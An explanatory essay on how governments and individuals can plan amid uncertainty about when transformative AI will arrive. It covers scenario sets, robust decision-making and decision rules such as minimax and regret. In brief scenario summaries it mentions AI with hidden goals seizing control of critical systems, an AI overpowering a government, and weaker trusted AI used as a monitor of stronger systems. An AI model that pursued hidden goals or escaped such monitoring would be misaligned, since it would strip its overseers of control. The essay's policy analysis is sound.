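| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | The United States and China race, and AI with hidden goals gains control of critical systems |

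Suppose a ministry wants to retrain 50,000 accountants for other office jobs. In Slow Burn, only certain professions lose many jobs, so the plan could work. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, and the new jobs might disappear before the courses end. The ministry might therefore offer shorter courses, training for work away from a desk, or income support that doesn't depend on finding another office job.

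#### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also describes five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. They differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI progress fast and whether one developer dominates. Each scenario has two endings.

The team began with 25 factors and kept nine that were fairly independent. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations, which the team narrowed down and grouped by similarity. Outside experts then changed some of the results. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but reviewers suggested it could also lead to a long standoff, so Arms Race now has an ending for each.

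#### What a set adds and what it leaves out

A single scenario combines several assumptions, so a planner can't easily tell which of them her plan depends on. For example, a plan that works in both endings of AI 2027 may still fail if AI progress stalls. Testing the plan against several scenarios, including a stall, will expose that weakness. Using several scenarios also makes it less likely that everyone will start from the same date.

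But neither of these sets gives probabilities. The Government Office for Science left them out of scope, and CFG considered them but decided to focus on what each future would require. Someone who sees five scenarios side by side may start to treat each as 20% likely, yet a ministry should respond very differently to a 2% chance of Take-Off than to a 40% chance. Convergence Analysis therefore recommends using scenarios alongside forecasts. If a plan works in three scenarios and fails in two, the planner knows she needs a forecast of how likely those two are.

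Scenario writers also choose futures according to what they want to examine. CFG left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. In the British set, the only scenario with the fastest progress also has an arms race and AI with hidden goals. If a plan fails in that scenario, a minister can't tell whether the cause was the speed, the arms race or the hidden goals. The British set also generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, while acknowledging that laws, costs or distrust could prevent this.

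Scenarios also go out of date. CFG finished its set in April 2025, and its Plateau scenario has progress levelling off by late 2026, which hasn't happened. The British set, written a year later, puts its slowdown after 2028. A plateau is still possible, but a planner who keeps the old date will test her plan against a timeline already known to be wrong.

The two sets of scenarios and AI 2027 aren't fully independent either. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on CFG's drafts, so its Take-off scenario adds little to the evidence for their scenario in AI 2027.

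### Robust decision-making

A handful of scenarios can miss the combination of conditions that would ruin a plan. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making to search for such combinations systematically. They designed it for deep uncertainty, in which people can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Lempert's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, for problems such as climate change. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* adds that advice based on predictions can undermine trust when even the experts are sure to be surprised.

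So the analysts begin with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. Lempert (2021) gives the example of an expensive plan to clean up Los Angeles's water. The analysts ask whether the plan would still meet its goals in a changing climate and, if not, what the city could do.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a four-step cycle. Here is how it might work for a hypothetical government that wants to be able to test every leading AI model before its release.

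1. **Frame the decision.** The government plans to hire and train 200 specialists over four years. It doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive (eight possible years), how many companies will lead (five possibilities), how fast its staff will leave for better-paid jobs (three), or whether companies will let them examine the models (two).
2. **Run the plan through many futures.** These possibilities make 240 combinations, and a computer model estimates how the plan does in each.
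3. **Find what the failures have in common.** Suppose the plan fails in 54 futures. In 45 of them, AI arrives within three years and companies refuse access.
4. **Compare ways to fix it.** The government could pass a law on access now, or arrange to borrow university staff in an emergency. It compares the costs, picks a change and runs the new plan through the same futures.

The government didn't have to agree on the year very strong AI will arrive to learn that it should worry more about an early arrival without access to the AI than about staff turnover. The decision-makers continue this process until they settle on a robust plan, one that does acceptably in many credible futures even if it is the best in none.

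This doesn't mean the original plan had a 54 in 240 chance of failing, because nobody has shown that the futures are equally likely. As with the principle of indifference, the share of futures in which the plan fails depends on how the analysts divide up the possibilities. Anyone who ranks plans by the share of futures in which they succeed is implicitly assigning probabilities to those futures.

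The method also needs a believable model for the second step. Engineers understand quite well how rain carries pollution into a river, but nobody has a comparable model of how a law would affect a race between AI companies. A computer model of AI will therefore mostly show what its programmers' guesses imply. Running it 10,000 times can still reveal a combination of conditions that planners overlooked, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

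### Choosing between three plans

To choose a plan, the government also needs a way to compare a good result in one future with a bad result in another. Suppose it has a fixed budget to prepare for transformative AI. It could spend everything on emergency measures, betting that AI arrives early, or everything on universities, institutions and treaties, betting that it arrives late. Or it could divide the money. The table gives a made-up loss for each plan, so lower is better.

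| Plan | Early arrival | Middle | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on early | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Bet on late | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Mixed | 40 | 40 | 25 |

If the chances of early, middle and late arrival are 20%, 40% and 40%, the expected loss from betting on early is:

0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 60 = 48

The same calculation gives the other results below.

| Plan | Expected loss at 20/40/40 | Expected loss at 50/30/20 | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
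|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on early | 48 | 37 | 60 | 50 |
| Bet on late | 44 | 67 | 100 | 80 |
| Mixed | 34 | 37 | 40 | 20 |

The mixed plan is clearly best at 20/40/40 and ties with betting on early arrival at 50/30/20. If early arrival is more likely than that, betting on it is best. At 60/25/15, for example, its expected loss is about 34, compared with 38 for the mixed plan. Two ministers could put the chance of early arrival at 20% and 50%, and neither would have a reason to reject the mixed plan.

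Mixing isn't always this attractive, because some measures are useless at half strength. If half the money bought an evacuation plan without any buses, the mixed plan's losses might be 70, 50 and 40. With probabilities of 20/40/40, its expected loss would be 50, the highest of the three plans.

#### Choosing without probabilities

A government that can't agree on any probabilities could choose the plan whose worst possible loss is smallest. Here that is the mixed plan, which loses at most 40. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on models that combine the climate with the economy, warns that this rule is often too conservative. Under the rule, the choice depends only on each plan's worst loss, however unlikely that loss is.

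Another rule uses regret, the difference between a plan's result and that of the best available plan in the same future. If AI arrives early, the best plan loses 20 and the mixed plan loses 40, so the mixed plan's regret is 20. Its regret is 0 for middle arrival and 15 for late arrival. Its greatest regret is therefore 20, compared with 50 for betting on early arrival and 80 for betting on late arrival. A government that wants to minimise its greatest regret picks the mixed plan.

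One serious fault of the regret rule is that it ignores how likely each future is. It would still pick the mixed plan if early arrival were 90% likely and the other two futures 5% each, even though that plan's expected loss would then be 39, compared with 24 for betting on early arrival.

The rule's recommendation can also change when someone adds a bad option. Suppose an adviser proposes a reckless plan that would gain 20 if AI came early and lose 200 otherwise. Hardly anyone would choose it, but it raises the best possible result for early arrival from a loss of 20 to a gain of 20. The mixed plan's greatest regret rises to 60, while the greatest regret from betting on early arrival stays at 50. The rule now favours betting on early arrival, even though neither that bet nor the mixed plan has changed.

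Regret in the everyday sense can mislead people too. Someone who spends four years on a project that becomes useless because very strong AI arrives early will probably feel foolish. But she may still have chosen well, just as a homeowner can be right to insure a house that never burns down.

Advocates of robust decision-making often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing a plan that is good enough in as many futures as possible. *Tough enough* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) assesses the case for this rule and compares several ways of stating it precisely. In the table above, the result depends on how large a loss is acceptable. If the limit is 45, only the mixed plan is good enough in all three futures. If the limit is 30, each plan is good enough in exactly one future, so the rule doesn't favor any of them.

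No decision rule works well in every case. The climate paper likewise concludes that none of the methods it reviews gives policymakers a unique answer. A government can still try several rules. If they all lead to the same plan, it can stop arguing about which rule to use. If they lead to different plans, it should ask how likely early arrival would have to be to change its choice, and whether it can defend a probability above or below that threshold.

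### Resilience or precaution

Much of the argument about AI policy is about whether to prepare for harm or prevent it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for resilience in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, which would give institutions time to notice problems and respond. They want governments to strengthen defences that would be useful anyway, such as cybersecurity, incident reporting and technical expertise in the civil service. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers, arguing that such limits are hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose failures could spread everywhere.

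The case for stronger precaution is that people can recover only if they survive and still have some control. Nobody can restore a government's authority over an AI that has already overpowered it the way a hospital restores its records after a cyberattack. The Forethought note points out that the most promising defences use weaker, trusted AI to watch stronger systems. Very fast progress adds to the danger because the stronger systems may soon be too far ahead of the ones watching them.

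CFG's scenarios show how each approach could fail. In one ending of Plateau, a company releases a powerful model for anyone to download, with safeguards against misuse. Researchers break the safeguards, a wave of automated hacking follows, and nobody can recall the model. In Big AI, the United States moves to restrict such models after a series of deepfake crises, and a few companies take over the market. In one ending, they become so powerful that even governments can't challenge them. We can't judge from these stories which failure is more likely, but supporters of either approach should be able to explain how they would avoid its failure.

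Resilience is relatively cheap and helps in most futures, including many with powerful AI. It helps least in futures where disaster is fast and permanent, so much of the dispute is about how likely such a disaster is. Some of the dispute is also about who should hold power, which better forecasts wouldn't settle.

The two sides agree on some points. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI 2027 team published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds much stronger systems, and that such systems would not be normal if they came soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that companies should be more open and accept audits. They wanted governments to build the expertise to follow what happens inside AI companies, and to watch for an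 intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret.

A government could act on that list without deciding which side is right. But the sides don't agree on restricting who may build the strongest models, so someone still has to judge whether the danger justifies such restrictions.

### Careers, savings and attention

Ord guesses that if a person's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would remain her best about half the time after she allowed for the chance that very strong AI arrives early. He reasons that the best option is often several times better than the next. A doctorate that made someone three times as useful, but had a 30% chance of finishing too late, would still be worth about twice as much as the alternative. This calculation ignores what she could have done while studying, which matters more if she can already work on an urgent problem.

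A career in politics depends even more on timing. Someone who wins a minor office in 2028 may be influential by 2035, so Forethought considers support for such candidates more valuable if very strong AI takes that long to arrive. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if it arrives soon. Ord wants the whole community's work to cover the range of credible dates, so each person can prepare for only some of them. One person might take a post in a testing laboratory while another starts a degree.

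In case AI takes longer than expected, he would also be less willing to compromise his values to please whoever currently runs the leading companies or the government, since other people may be in charge by the time it matters. He would avoid claims that would discredit him if nothing dramatic had happened by 2035.

There is less advice about money. Forethought notes that, for money set aside for doing good, investments in today's leading AI companies are most useful if very strong AI arrives soon. If it takes longer, those companies' shares are more likely to crash, or other companies to overtake them. Both of the slower British scenarios include a market fall in 2028, though neither scenario comes with a probability. A donor who plans to spend the money in 2040 therefore shouldn't assume that investments suited to an early arrival will also suit a late one. Household savings are different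 because a family may need the money for rent whatever happens to AI.

Ord's advice about attention is easier to follow. People who take late arrival seriously should spend less time on daily news about AI and which company is ahead. The company leading today may not exist in 2035. Someone who follows that news for an hour a day spends about nine working weeks a year on it.
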